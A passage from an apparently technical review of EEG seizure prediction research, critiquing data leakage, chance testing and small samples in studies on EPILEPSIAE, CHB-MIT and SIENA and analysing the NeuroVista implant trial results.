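Gaps in a recording can make prediction look easier. In 2011 Park and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 97.5% with 0.27 false alarms per hour on 18 of the Freiburg patients. Alvarado-Rojas, Valderrama and colleagues (2014), in *Slow modulations of high-frequency activity (40–140 Hz) discriminate preictal changes*, objected that the preictal and interictal segments were separated by gaps. If the two kinds of segment come from different days, an algorithm can tell them apart by anything that changed in between, such as a drug dose or a loose electrode. Alvarado-Rojas and colleagues tested their own method on continuous intracranial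 recordings from 53 EPILEPSIAE patients and reported an average sensitivity of 47% with 0.94 false alarms per hour.

### One algorithm on four collections

Andrade and colleagues used the design Costa and colleagues had published earlier the same year, training on each EPILEPSIAE patient's first seizures and testing on the later ones. Both papers report the same number of patients, sensitivity (13%), false alarm rate (0.36 per hour) and number of patients with above-chance prediction (5 of 40). They appear to describe one result, so the second paper is not a replication of the first.

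Andrade and colleagues could split CHB-MIT chronologically in the same way, but not the two collections of clips. For these, they put about 70% of the preictal files in the training set and the rest in the test set, keeping all files from one seizure in the same set. They also selected as many interictal files as preictal ones. The clips had no times, so they could not run alarms over them and scored every five-second window separately instead. Specificity in the table below is the share of interictal windows that the classifier labeled correctly.

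| Collection | Subjects | Sensitivity, alarms | False alarms per hour | Sensitivity, windows | Specificity, windows | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPILEPSIAE | 40 | 13% | 0.36 | 42% | 69% | 0.56 |
| CHB-MIT | 6 | 28% | 0.53 | 45% | 58% | 0.52 |
| American Epilepsy Society | 7 | – | – | 48% | 64% | 0.56 |
| Epilepsy Ecosystem | 3 | – | – | 75% | 37% | 0.54 |

The classifier's sensitivity was much higher on Epilepsy Ecosystem (75%) than on the other databases, but it also flagged 63% of the interictal windows there. Flagging 63% of all windows at random would have given a sensitivity of 63%, so the classifier beat chance by 12 percentage points. On EPILEPSIAE it beat chance by 11 points (42% against 31%). It was about equally weak on both databases but gave more warnings on Epilepsy Ecosystem.

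Predictions also beat chance for more subjects when windows were scored instead of alarms, with 50 of 56 subjects compared with 6 of 46. The 50 included 39 of the 40 EPILEPSIAE patients, which is hard to reconcile with an average AUC of 0.56. Andrade and colleagues conclude that ignoring the order of events gives better results that may not carry over to real life.

These results can't show which database is easier, partly because the recordings also differed in species, age and electrodes. A neural network trained on EPILEPSIAE recordings removed noise from that collection, while the others got ordinary filters. The groups were also small. Predictions beat chance for one of six CHB-MIT patients (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 64%) and 5 of 40 EPILEPSIAE patients (4% to 27%).

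The differences between studies of the same collection are larger. Andrade and colleagues list three other studies of CHB-MIT, with sensitivities of 81% to 97% and at most 0.16 false alarms per hour. One of these had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.52 for Andrade and colleagues. Better classifiers may explain part of this, but the other studies also chose different patients and required only one to five minutes' notice instead of ten. Splitting windows at random between training and test sets can also raise scores. On EPILEPSIAE, the four other studies in the comparison had sensitivities of only 16% to 47%.

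Leaving out patients for whom prediction failed also raises the reported results. Andrade and colleagues show that the 13% on EPILEPSIAE becomes 50% if they count only patients with at least one predicted seizure, and 67% if they count only the five whose predictions beat chance, but nobody could have identified either group before the test.

### The larger EPILEPSIAE studies

The strongest evidence for a preictal state in this database comes from Alvarado-Rojas and colleagues, who analyzed 531 days of recordings with 558 seizures. Bursts of fast brain activity tend to occur at a particular point in the cycle of slower waves. The software measured this point at every electrode once a minute and raised an alarm when enough of the measurements fell within a range chosen from the first few seizures. On the later seizures, the method beat random alarms in 7 of 53 patients (13.2%). By chance,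 two or three patients would be expected to pass at the 5% significance level, and the probability of seven or more passing is 1.6%.

So the EEG probably contained some warning in a few patients. Sleep could also explain the result, because it changes the EEG and many of these seizures came at night. Alvarado-Rojas and colleagues checked this by testing alarms based only on the strength of the slow waves. These alarms did better than chance in four patients, but only one of them was among the seven, which is evidence against sleep being the whole explanation. Even in the seven, the method predicted only 68% of seizures, with 0.33 false alarms per hour, or about eight a day.

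Pinto, Coelho and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable EEG seizure prediction using a multiobjective evolutionary algorithm*, used software to search for the features. It starts with 100 random candidates, each consisting of five features and a preictal period. It scores them on a patient's first three seizures, recombines the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for 50 generations. The score also rewards candidates that use few electrodes, because fewer electrodes would be more comfortable to wear.

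In 93 patients, the selected candidates correctly classified 97% of preictal windows and 96% of interictal ones during the search. On the 238 later seizures, their alarms had an average sensitivity of 16%. Window classification and alarm sensitivity are different measures, but the drop is large enough that Pinto and colleagues suspect overfitting. Their method beat chance in 30 patients (32%), and a more conventional method they ran for comparison did so in 33 (35%).

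Only nine patients were above chance with both methods. If each method's above-chance patients were a random selection, the expected overlap would be 30 × 33 / 93, or about 11. If some patients' seizures were generally easier to predict, the overlap should have been larger than that. Pinto and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that different patients need different methods, but chance explains it at least as well.

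The choice of chance test also matters. Pinto and colleagues compared their method with shuffled seizure times. Alvarado-Rojas and colleagues used the formula for random alarms, and so did Direito and colleagues in a 2017 study of 218 EPILEPSIAE patients. Direito's group had a higher average sensitivity (39%) than Pinto's, but their method beat chance in only about 11% of patients.

In Costa and colleagues' comparison, the best-known result is that the share of patients for whom the algorithms beat chance rose from 12.5% with prediction to 50% with forecasting. Part of this rise also comes from a change of test, because the 12.5% is based on a test of sensitivity and the 50% on a test of the Brier score. When the sensitivity test is used for both, the share rises from 12.5% to 37.5%, and for their neural networks only from 20% to 25%.

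The 50% is also weak evidence because Costa and colleagues again compared each patient's score only with the average of the shuffled scores. A forecast with no skill will beat that average about half the time, and their three classifiers did so in 50%, 47.5% and 45% of patients.

### Why a hospital stay differs from daily life

Patients are admitted to these wards to have their seizures recorded, and the staff try to make seizures happen. *Unsupervised EEG preictal interval identification in patients with drug-resistant epilepsy* notes that the EPILEPSIAE hospitals reduced the number and dose of patients' drugs. Patients may also have to go without sleep, and most must stay in bed under constant observation, which adds stress.

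All of this can affect the EEG. As the drugs leave the body over several days, brain activity changes and seizures become more frequent. An algorithm trained on the first three seizures may then do worse on the fifth than it would at home, because the EEG has changed. But if most of the interictal data come from the first days and most of the seizures from the last, an algorithm can score misleadingly well by detecting a low drug level.

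The hospital stay is too short to separate these effects. A week includes only seven nights, all with the same hospital routine, and no complete monthly cycle. Pinto, Leal and colleagues, in *On the clinical acceptance of black-box systems for EEG seizure prediction*, add that patients may need time to get used to the equipment, so the first part of a recording may be unusable.

Seizures on the ward also tend to come close together. Costa, Dümpelmann and Teixeira kept only EPILEPSIAE seizures at least four hours apart, which reduced the count from 2,856 to 1,822. The EEG often stays abnormal after a seizure, so an algorithm can seem to predict the second seizure of a cluster by detecting the lingering effects of the first. Alvarado-Rojas and colleagues required a gap of only 1.5 hours, which makes this more likely than the 4.5-hour gap used by Andrade and colleagues.

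Frequent seizures also leave too little interictal time. Andrade and colleagues had 20.8 hours of recording per seizure in EPILEPSIAE, 12.3 in the American Epilepsy Society data, 7.8 in CHB-MIT and 4.4 in Epilepsy Ecosystem. Someone with two seizures a month has about 365 hours per seizure. Suppose each seizure has one preictal hour, and an algorithm flags half of the preictal hours and a fifth of the interictal ones. The share of flagged hours that are preictal is then 42% with 4.4 hours per seizure, 11% with 20.8 hours and less than 1% with 365 hours.

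Training has the same problem. To save computing time, Pinto, Coelho and colleagues used only the last four hours before each training seizure, and they call this their most significant limitation. If those seizures all came in the afternoon, the algorithm would never have been trained on a night without a seizure.

Costa and colleagues suggest that the hospital data may explain their poor results. That is plausible, but these studies can't show whether the problem is the database or the method. The AUC was no better on the Epilepsy Ecosystem recordings, which came from daily life, although those patients were chosen because they were difficult cases.

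### What four seizures can establish

After three seizures for training, few patients have many left for the test. Suppose that four remain and the algorithm catches three, a sensitivity of 75%. The exact 95% confidence interval contains every true sensitivity that is reasonably compatible with this result. Its lower limit is the value of *p* at which three or more hits would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which three or fewer would:

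$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.19$$

$$1 - p^4 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.99$$

The true sensitivity could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. That range includes 30%, the sensitivity expected from random warnings that cover 30% of the time. Predicting four out of four seizures gives an interval from 40% to 100%, and predicting one out of one gives an interval from 3% to 100%.

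Many results in these studies rest on only a few test seizures per patient. In the study of 93 patients, 31 had only one test seizure. The conventional method predicted every test seizure with an acceptable false alarm rate in eight patients, of whom seven had one test seizure and the eighth had two. For one patient with eight seizures, predictions beat chance in an earlier study by the same group, which tested on three of those seizures, but not in the 2022 study, which tested the new method on five.

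A strict test can instead miss an algorithm that works. In the study by Alvarado-Rojas and colleagues, 17 of the 53 patients had only two test seizures. With a one-hour preictal period, an algorithm that catches both seizures can pass at the 5% limit if it gives no more than about one false alarm every four hours. If it catches only one, it can give no more than about one every 39 hours. The algorithm didn't pass in any of the 17 patients. Two other patients had four test seizures each, and the algorithm caught all of them. In one patient it gave 0.63 false alarms per hour, and random alarms at that rate would catch all four seizures about 5% of the time. In the other it gave 1.79 per hour, and random alarms would catch all four 48% of the time, so only the first patient's result counted as above chance.

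Costa, Dümpelmann and Teixeira looked for patients whose seizures cluster at certain times of day, and ran the same analysis on random times to measure how often small samples produce patterns by chance. A pattern appeared in 66% of simulations with four random seizures per patient, 19% with eight, and 7% with ten. In the real data, 55% of patients with three to eight lead seizures seemed to have a pattern, compared with 30% of those with nine or more. Only 50 of the 280 patients had nine or more.

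Across Costa and colleagues' 40 patients, the algorithm's average sensitivity was 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 21%, so it clearly performed poorly overall. But the average doesn't show which patients a warning device would work for. Finding that out requires recording far more seizures from each person. If an algorithm predicted 30 of one person's 40 seizures, its sensitivity would be 75%, with a confidence interval of 59% to 87%. Narrowing that interval to ten points either side would take about 70 seizures, or three years of recording for someone who has two a month.

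## Deep learning on public scalp recordings: data leakage and unseen patients

Researchers can pool recordings from many patients to make up for the shortage of seizures per person. This suits deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns its own features from the EEG, because such networks need far more examples than one hospital stay provides. Most of this work uses CHB-MIT, the free collection of children's scalp recordings, and many papers report near-perfect results on it. For example, *Preictal Period Optimization for Deep Learning-Based Epileptic Seizure Prediction* (Koutsouvelis, Chybowski and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUC of 0.99 across 19 cases.

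These results are rarely reproduced when the network is tested on new patients. The main reason is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the algorithm during training or tuning.

### One minute of EEG in both sets

In *Patient-independent Epileptic Seizure Prediction using Deep Learning Models*, Dissanayake, Fernando and colleagues (2020) cut the CHB-MIT recordings into 158,902 windows of 10 seconds, about half of them preictal (from the hour before a seizure). To get more preictal examples, they let neighboring preictal windows overlap by 2 seconds. They then divided the windows into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. All 24 cases appeared in both training and test sets. Their best network classified 91.5% of the test windows correctly.

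Suppose that 10-second windows start every 5 seconds, so each overlaps the next by 5 seconds, and that a random tenth of them go into the test set. A test window covering seconds 20 to 30 has neighbors covering seconds 15 to 25 and 25 to 35. There is an 81% chance (0.9²) that both neighbors are in the training set, in which case the network has trained on every second of the test window with the correct label. The chance that neither is in the training set is only 1%. With the 2-second overlap that Dissanayake and colleagues used, the neighbors contain 4 of the test window's 10 seconds.

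Removing the overlap doesn't solve the problem. The hour before a seizure contains 360 separate windows, all labeled preictal, and about 324 of them go into training. If an electrode is drying out during that hour, it will affect all 360 windows. The network can then label the 36 or so test windows correctly by recognizing the bad electrode, which won't help it predict the next seizure.

Jemal, Abou-Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Domain adaptation for EEG-based, cross-subject epileptic seizure prediction*, describe their 10-second windows as non-overlapping. With patients mixed, they still got an accuracy of 97.4% on CHB-MIT and 96.0% on SIENA, a collection of recordings from 14 Italian adults. But they list 278,650 windows for SIENA, whose 128 hours of EEG can be divided into at most 46,080 separate 10-second windows. The windows must have overlapped or been shorter than stated.

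A network can also use the patient's identity as a shortcut. One network that Dissanayake and colleagues trained identified which of the 24 cases a window came from with 95% accuracy, although neighboring windows inflate this figure too. If a child contributed more preictal than interictal windows, a network that identified the child could label all of that child's windows "preictal" and would be right more than half the time.

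### Leaks that remain when a whole seizure is held out

Koutsouvelis and colleagues trained a separate network for each patient and held out one whole seizure at a time (leave-one-seizure-out), so no preictal window from the test seizure could enter the training set. But they drew the interictal training and test windows at random from the same pool, so most interictal test windows still had close neighbors in the training set. This inflates the specificity of 95.3%. It might also inflate the sensitivity of 99.3%, because a network fitted closely to a patient's interictal recordings could label anything that differs from them as preictal.

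The preictal periods of different seizures can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to seizures. Koutsouvelis and colleagues excluded only the first hour after a seizure from the preictal data. If a child had seizures at 2:00 and 3:30, the network could train on the hour before the first and be tested on the half hour before the second. Both recordings would come from the same night, with the same electrodes and a similar drug level.

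Leave-one-seizure-out also lets the network train on data recorded after the test seizure, as in the retrospective test on the hypothetical patient Ruth. While doctors are withdrawing a patient's drugs, a network tested on day three can train on seizures from days two and four, and the EEG on day three is probably somewhere between the EEGs on those days. *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using CSP and LDA for Scalp EEG Signals* has the same flaw with whole recordings. For each patient, its algorithm trained on all but one, regardless of their order.

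Koutsouvelis and colleagues ran their networks on several hours of continuous EEG before some of the seizures. For one seizure, the output settled on "preictal" 218 minutes before onset, although they had trained that network to treat only the last 45 minutes as preictal. Perhaps the preictal state had already begun by then, or perhaps the network had learned to recognize that part of the hospital stay, which would be a form of data leakage.

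Developers can also leak information by using the test data to choose settings. Koutsouvelis and colleagues tried four lengths for the preictal period in each patient and kept the one that worked best on the test seizures. This probably had little effect, since the choice changed the F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct) by at most 3.2% in any patient.

The alarm threshold can matter more, as Dana and Ahmed (2026) showed in *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting*. They combined eight models and tested them on each CHB-MIT case after training on the others. They set the threshold on data from the training patients, aiming for at most one false alarm per hour. The system caught 93% of seizures with 0.95 false alarms per hour on those data, but only 73% with 1.25 false alarms per hour on the unseen cases.

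For comparison, Dana and Ahmed also chose thresholds using the test patients' own labels. In the 20 cases they used for this, sensitivity fell from 74% to 61%, but the false alarm rate dropped from 1.24 to the intended 0.95 per hour. Reporting only the 61% and 0.95 figures would be misleading, because nobody knew how to achieve that false alarm rate in a new patient.

They disclose that their system also had an internal leak. Because of a difference in how the software ordered the patients, 93% of the data used to set the threshold came from patients who were also in the neural networks' training pool. The test patients stayed separate, so the leak doesn't inflate the final result, but it may partly explain why the threshold worked so much better during development.

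### How many studies test on unseen patients

In *A systematic review of cross-patient approaches for EEG epileptic seizure prediction*, Shafiezadeh, Duma and colleagues (2024) examined 534 full texts on scalp EEG and found 21 that tested on unseen patients, which they give as 4% of the field. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CG-MambaNet*, cite the review as finding that over 96% of 119 studies used random or patient-specific splits. The number of studies should be 534. The percentage is right, but it comes from subtracting the 21 texts from the total, which leaves 513, or 96.1%.

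Some of the 96% of studies may have no leaks, because Shafiezadeh and colleagues count patient-specific tests as randomized splitting, and such tests can be done without leakage. The chronological test by Costa and colleagues, for example, is the kind that would be counted in the 96%. Shafiezadeh and colleagues don't report how many of the 513 studies had windows from the same hour in both the training and test sets.

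It is hard to tell from an abstract whether a model was tested on new patients, because papers use "patient-independent" to mean different things. Dissanayake and colleagues call their 91.5% result "patient-independent" because one network serves all 24 cases, while Shafiezadeh and colleagues use the term for tests on new patients. Shafiezadeh's group suspects a similar confusion in one of the 21 studies, which reported 100% accuracy on unseen patients but didn't describe its test clearly and may have used a random split.

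Among the other 20 studies, those that reported accuracy without using any data from the new patient got between 50% and 86%. Every study that also ran an easier test, with the same patients in the training and test sets, did worse on unseen patients. Nineteen of the 21 studies used CHB-MIT, so even the careful studies depend mostly on the same two dozen cases. Shafiezadeh and colleagues point out that researchers can end up designing models that suit one small collection.

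### The same network on known and unknown patients

The clearest evidence comes from studies that tested the same network both on patients in its training data and on unseen patients. In a leave-one-patient-out test, researchers train on all patients but one, test on the patient left out, and repeat this for each patient.

| Study | Recordings | Accuracy, patients mixed | Accuracy, unseen patients |
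|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | CHB-MIT, 24 cases | 91.5% | 58.6% |
| Jemal and colleagues | CHB-MIT, 22 cases | 97.4% | 63.5% |
| Jemal and colleagues | SIENA, 12 patients | 96.0% | 48.7% |

In the leave-one-patient-out tests by Jemal and colleagues, the average AUC was 0.69 on CHB-MIT, clearly better than chance (0.5), and 0.48 on SIENA, no better than chance. Leakage may not explain all of the drop from the mixed test, because predicting seizures may be harder in a new patient than in one whose earlier seizures are known. The mixed test can't separate these two effects.

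Jemal and colleagues then tried domain adaptation, which adjusts a network to a new patient using EEG without seizure labels. The network has three parts. A feature extractor *φ* turns each window into a set of numbers, a classifier *F* uses them to label the window preictal or interictal, and a discriminator *D* uses them to guess whether the window came from the training patients or the new one. The training goal is

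$$\min_{\phi,F}\;\max_{D}\;\left[L_{\text{task}}(\phi,F)-\lambda L_{\text{domain}}(\phi,D)\right]$$

Here *L*<sub>task</sub> is the classifier's error on the training patients, *L*<sub>domain</sub> is the discriminator's error, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce its error and the feature extractor to increase that error. If this succeeds, the features no longer identify which patient a window came from, and a classifier trained on the old patients is more likely to work on the new one.

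With adaptation, the AUC rose to 0.75 on CHB-MIT and 0.61 on SIENA. Each figure is the best of three variants, and a different variant performed best on each collection. The best variant on CHB-MIT scored only 0.52 on SIENA. The best variant on SIENA scored 0.74 on CHB-MIT, so using it for both would have lowered the CHB-MIT result only slightly, but nobody could have known that in advance. The method also adapted to the windows it was then tested on. A new patient would have to record EEG for some time before the first warning, although nobody would need to label the recording.

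### The cross-patient models of 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.82 on unseen CHB-MIT patients, the highest among the studies they compare. They tested on the same 22 cases, without adaptation. Their network filters each electrode's signal, models the links between electrodes, and then detects patterns over time. *CLSP-REQA*, another 2026 model without adaptation, reached 0.74.

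On SIENA, Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the best of Jemal and colleagues' adapted networks. Chen and colleagues used only six of the 14 patients, because the others had no uninterrupted 30 minutes of EEG before a seizure. The exclusions don't explain the improvement, because Jemal and colleagues' network averaged 0.44 on those six patients without adaptation and 0.62 with it. However, Chen and colleagues used a 30-minute preictal period, and Jemal and colleagues used 60 minutes. When Chen and colleagues modeled the links between electrodes, the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.82 on CHB-MIT but fell slightly on SIENA, although they describe a gain on both in the text.

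The model's false alarm rate of 0.32 per hour looks better than it is because Chen and colleagues merged consecutive warnings into one alarm, however long it lasted. Before merging, the network flagged about 24% of interictal windows. If the merged alarms cover a similar share of the time, each lasts about 44 minutes on average, and the patient spends almost a quarter of the day under false warnings.

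An AUC of 0.82 in unseen patients also doesn't prove that the network found a preictal state. Chen and colleagues took interictal windows only from periods at least four hours from any seizure. As in the earlier hospital studies, the network may have detected differences in sleep, time of day or drug level instead. Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with a simple sleep detector.

Dana and Ahmed classed nearly all time outside the preictal period as interictal, including the hours close to a seizure. On the same collection, their system had an AUC of 0.49 for single windows. It still predicted 97 of 141 seizures, and they calculated that random alarms would have predicted only 60, a difference of 6.6 standard deviations.

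That calculation underestimates how many seizures random alarms would catch. It assumes that alarms can follow each other at any interval, but the system stays silent for 30 minutes after each one. Two alarms therefore can't fall in the same half-hour preictal period, so the same number of alarms catches more seizures. At 1.25 alarms per hour, a given half hour has a 62.5% chance of containing an alarm, compared with 46% without the silent period. At each patient's own alarm rate, random alarms with the same silent period would catch about 84 of the 141 seizures. The system still did better, by about 2.6 standard deviations, but the improvement would make little practical difference to a patient who gets 30 false alarms a day.

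Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *FAPEX*, tested their network more broadly, on 12 data sets from people, dogs, rats and macaques. No subject appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The network splits each signal into amplitude and phase with filters that it adjusts during training. It had the highest sensitivity on every data set of all the models they compared. They see this as evidence for a distinct, identifiable preictal state.

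The results are hard to compare with the others because the 12 sets didn't include CHB-MIT and eight of them had seven subjects or fewer. In one set of five people, nearly every rival model also reached an AUC of at least 0.998. When two dozen different networks all do this well, the two classes probably differ in something more obvious than a subtle change before seizures. The largest set, with intracranial recordings from 73 people, is more informative, and the AUC there was 0.81.

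Zheng and colleagues scored short segments, mostly four seconds long, and their measures don't include false alarms per hour or time in warning. They also trained on one data set and tested on another, in some cases moving from rats to children. They report these results as improvements over two other models, often more than 30% without any data from the new set, but the scores can still be poor if the other models scored poorly.

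### Why patients differ

Seizures start in different places in different people. A focus in the left temporal lobe affects different electrodes from one in the right frontal lobe, and some seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start. Zheng and colleagues add that hospitals place electrodes differently, especially inside the skull, where each patient's layout depends on what the surgeons are looking for. Drugs and age also change the EEG. The CHB-MIT patients range from toddlers to young adults, while the youngest SIENA patient is 20. CHB-MIT doesn't list its patients' types of epilepsy, so researchers can't check whether a model works for one type and fails for another.

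The changes before a seizure may also differ between patients. *Seizure Prediction in EEG Signals Using STFT and Domain Adaptation* describes how the boundary that best separates preictal from interictal EEG runs in different directions in different patients. Suppose fast activity increases before one child's seizures and decreases before another's. A network trained on the first child would give the second higher risk scores when no seizure was coming than before a seizure, so its AUC for the second child would be below 0.5. Other patients may have no preictal change at all, in which case no model could predict their seizures.

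Without adaptation, Jemal and colleagues got AUCs from 0.29 to 0.96 for individual patients in CHB-MIT. The cases that were easy for their network, such as 11, 13 and 22, were also the easiest for Chen and colleagues, and case 1 was the hardest for both. So the differences come largely from the recordings rather than the choice of network. An AUC of 0.29 could mean that the preictal change is reversed, but with about seven seizures it could also be chance.

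Some of the variation is between recordings of the same patient. Koutsouvelis and colleagues note that cases 1 and 21 are the same child, recorded a year and a half apart. Leave-one-patient-out tests that treat them as two patients therefore have a small leak, but it doesn't seem to have helped. Jemal and colleagues' network scored 0.29 on the first recording and 0.88 on the second, and Chen and colleagues' scored 0.59 and 0.89. If one child can differ this much between hospital stays, a model fitted to a single stay might not work for long, even on the same patient.

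### One model per patient or one for everyone

The argument for patient-specific models is that a network trained on everyone has to rely on what patients have in common, which may be very little. Adding data from the new patient seems to help. Dissanayake and colleagues raised accuracy from 58.6% to 83.3% by retraining their network on 100 windows from each new patient, and to 91.0% with 1,000. But these windows came from the same recordings as the test windows, so much of the gain could be due to leakage between neighboring windows.

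In the review by Shafiezadeh and colleagues, all 11 studies that adapted their models to new patients got better results than they had without adaptation. Some used all but one of the new patient's seizures, which is close to training a patient-specific model. Shafiezadeh's group used one or two seizures, a more realistic number. Its decision-tree classifier had an accuracy of 50% on unseen CHB-MIT patients in a 2023 study and 61% after calibration in a 2024 study, and a neural network reached 69%.

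Zheng and colleagues object that a patient-specific model needs a large amount of labeled data from each new patient and learns nothing from other patients. If a model needs three seizures for training, someone who has two a month must wear electrodes for about six weeks before the first warning, and someone who has one every two months must wear them for half a year.

The evidence that patient-specific models predict better is also weaker than it appears in the literature, because many of the high scores come from tests with data leakage. In the chronological test by Andrade and colleagues, the AUC on CHB-MIT was only 0.52, lower than the 0.69 that Jemal and colleagues got on patients not seen in training. The comparison is rough, since the classifiers and the selection of patients differed, and three seizures are very little data for training a patient-specific model. A sensible compromise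 is to start with a general model and update it as the patient's own seizures accumulate, but this needs testing in chronological order, with each update using only past seizures.

### Detecting seizures in private recordings

Poor performance on new patients is also a problem in seizure detection, which is easier than prediction. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* reports on the SzCORE challenge, a competition that tested 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of recordings from 65 people. The organizers kept the recordings private, so nobody could train or tune on them. Expert neurophysiologists had marked the seizures.

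The best algorithm found 37% of the seizures, and 29% of its detections were correct, giving an F1 score of 32%. It performed better than the methods in earlier challenges and the commercial systems the organizers used for comparison, but many of the developers had reported far higher scores for their own algorithms.

The SzCORE test was harder than leaving out one CHB-MIT patient at a time. In CHB-MIT, the unseen child still comes from the same hospital as the training patients, with similar equipment and the same conventions for marking seizures. A warning device would have to work with new equipment as well as new patients, and most cross-patient prediction models haven't been tested on both. SzCORE results also varied a lot between patients. The algorithms with the best overall F1 scores weren't the most consistent, and some that did well on average failed completely on particular patients.

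## The NeuroVista implant trial, the first prospective test in people

In March 2010, three hospitals in Melbourne began enrolling patients in a trial of an implant that would warn them of seizures while they lived at home. NeuroVista, the Seattle company that made the implant, trained a separate algorithm for each patient and then tested it on that patient's later seizures. Cook, O'Brien and colleagues reported the results in *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (2013). Five years later, Kuhlmann and colleagues still called it the only successful demonstration of prospective seizure prediction in people.

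The live test produced results for ten patients, and the warnings beat chance in nine. Only three patients had more than three quarters of their seizures during a warning, and two of them had just three seizures each.

### The implant and its three lights

Surgeons placed 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain, over the quadrant where they thought the seizures began. Wires under the skin of the neck led to a transmitter below the collarbone, which sent the EEG to a handheld unit (Cook, Varsavsky and colleagues, 2014, *The Dynamics of the Epileptic Brain Reveal Long-Memory Processes*). The unit showed a red light for a high risk of seizure, a white light for moderate risk and a blue light for low risk.

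The unit also recorded sound when the patient pressed a button or the software detected a seizure, so researchers could listen for signs that an electrical seizure had come with symptoms. Patients with seizures from both temporal lobes got electrodes only on the side that produced more seizures, so the implant may have missed the beginning of some seizures.

NeuroVista had developed the algorithm on hospital recordings from over 200 patients. According to DiLorenzo and colleagues, its engineers tried more than 5,000 ways of summarizing the signal and checked the result on separate recordings from 49 patients, who had an average of four seizures each. The final software passed the signal from each of the 16 electrodes through six filters and analyzed each output in three ways, which gave 288 possible features. Training selected the best 16 features for each patient.

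A classifier compared the current values of those 16 features with stored examples from the same patient. The estimated risk rose when the values resembled examples from before seizures. A last step kept the light from flickering when the estimate hovered around a threshold.

### From 15 implants to ten results

To enter the trial, patients had to have focal seizures (which start in one part of the brain) that at least two drugs had failed to control. They also needed two to 12 disabling seizures a month, no seizure-free gap longer than 45 days, and stable drug doses for three months. The seizure-frequency rules selected people who had seizures often enough to train an algorithm quickly.

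During the data-collection phase after surgery, the handheld unit recorded but showed no warnings. This phase lasted until the patient had at least five lead seizures within one month, each preceded by eight hours of seizure-free EEG. NeuroVista then trained the algorithm and estimated its performance by testing it on held-back parts of the recording.

Patients could go on to the advisory phase if the red light's estimated sensitivity was above 65% and better than that of random warnings covering the same share of time. The Hospitalist's *Implanted EEG Device Predicts Seizures in Early Study* instead requires only that the sensitivity be "not statistically inferior" to 65%. That would be much easier to meet, because even predicting two of five seizures is not significantly below 65%. The difference in wording didn't matter for the 11 patients who passed, since their lowest estimate was 65%.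 The blue light had to pass a separate test against chance, and NeuroVista turned it on for only five of the ten patients with results.

In the advisory phase, patients saw the lights, and the algorithm ran live for four months.

| Stage | Patients | Who left before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 17 | Two chose other treatments |
| Implanted | 15 | One had the device removed because a wire pulled under the skin |
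| Completed data collection | 14 | Three had algorithms that failed the entry rule |
| Entered the advisory phase | 11 | One had the device removed after an infection |
| Have advisory results | 10 | – |

Published accounts disagree about the last stages of the trial. Kuhlmann and colleagues write that nine people entered the advisory phase, and HealthDay reports that the warnings beat chance in eight. DiLorenzo and colleagues write in one place that eight patients completed the four-month assessment and in another that ten did. Their patient-by-patient table resolves most of these discrepancies. It lists advisory results for ten people, and its earlier counts match those of Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, who report that 11 patients passed, three failed and one lost the device before training. Kuhlmann and colleagues' nine patients are these ten without patient 9, who had the worst result.

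### Performance in training and in live use

The table below gives the advisory results from DiLorenzo and colleagues, counting only seizures with confirmed symptoms. The last column is the probability that random warnings covering the same share of time would catch at least as many seizures, calculated with the binomial formula for the chance predictor.

| Patient | Seizures | Sensitivity | Time in red | Probability by chance |
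|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 100% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 31% | 3% |
| 1 | 7 | 86% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 21 | 71% | 41% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 36 | 63% | 28% | Under 0.1% |
| 13 | 26 | 57% | 28% | Under 1% |
| 3 | 58 | 56% | 29% | Under 0.1% |
| 11 | 11 | 56% | 15% | Under 1% |
| 10 | 109 | 54% | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| 9 | 49 | 18% | 11% | 8% |

In training, the patients who passed had estimated sensitivities between 65% and 100%. In live use the range was 18% to 100%, and six of the ten patients fell below the 65% required to enter that phase. Neurology Reviews' *Implantable Seizure Advisory System Has Strong Early Results* (2012) covered the first six patients to finish, four of whom had sensitivities between 56% and 63%, also below that threshold.

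The entry rule alone would produce some of this drop. Suppose an algorithm's true sensitivity is 60% and the training data contain 20 test seizures. It has a 42% chance of passing by catching at least 13 of them (65%). If it passes, its expected sensitivity in live use is still 60%. The rule screened out algorithms whose training scores fell below the threshold by chance, so those that reached live testing had training scores that were too high on average.

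Patient 9's algorithm caught only 18% of 49 seizures, and chance is a poor explanation for its drop in sensitivity after training. Even if the training estimate had been based on only five seizures, an algorithm with a true sensitivity of 18% would have caught four or more of them only 0.4% of the time. Either the algorithm had been overfitted or the patient's EEG or seizures had changed.

The average sensitivity across the ten patients was 66%, with the red light on 23% of the time. This average gives the two patients with three seizures as much weight as the one with 109. The warnings clearly contained information, but when all 323 seizures are pooled, only about 53% occurred during a red light.

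Sensitivity also depends on which seizures are counted. Patients did not report some seizures that looked like confirmed ones on the EEG. Including these lowers the average sensitivity to 61% and patient 11's from 56% to 39%. Kuhlmann and colleagues report that the algorithm caught 86% of patient 1's 13 seizures, which mixes the two counts. It caught six of the seven confirmed seizures (86%) and ten of all 13 (77%).

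### Three seizures out of three

Patients 2 and 14 both had a sensitivity of 100%, but the evidence is much stronger for patient 14. Patient 2's red light was on for 31% of the time, or more than seven hours a day. Random warnings covering that much time would catch all three seizures with a probability of

$$0.31^3 \approx 0.030$$

This passes the customary 5% limit, but not by much. The lower end *p* of the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity follows from

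$$p^3 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.29$$

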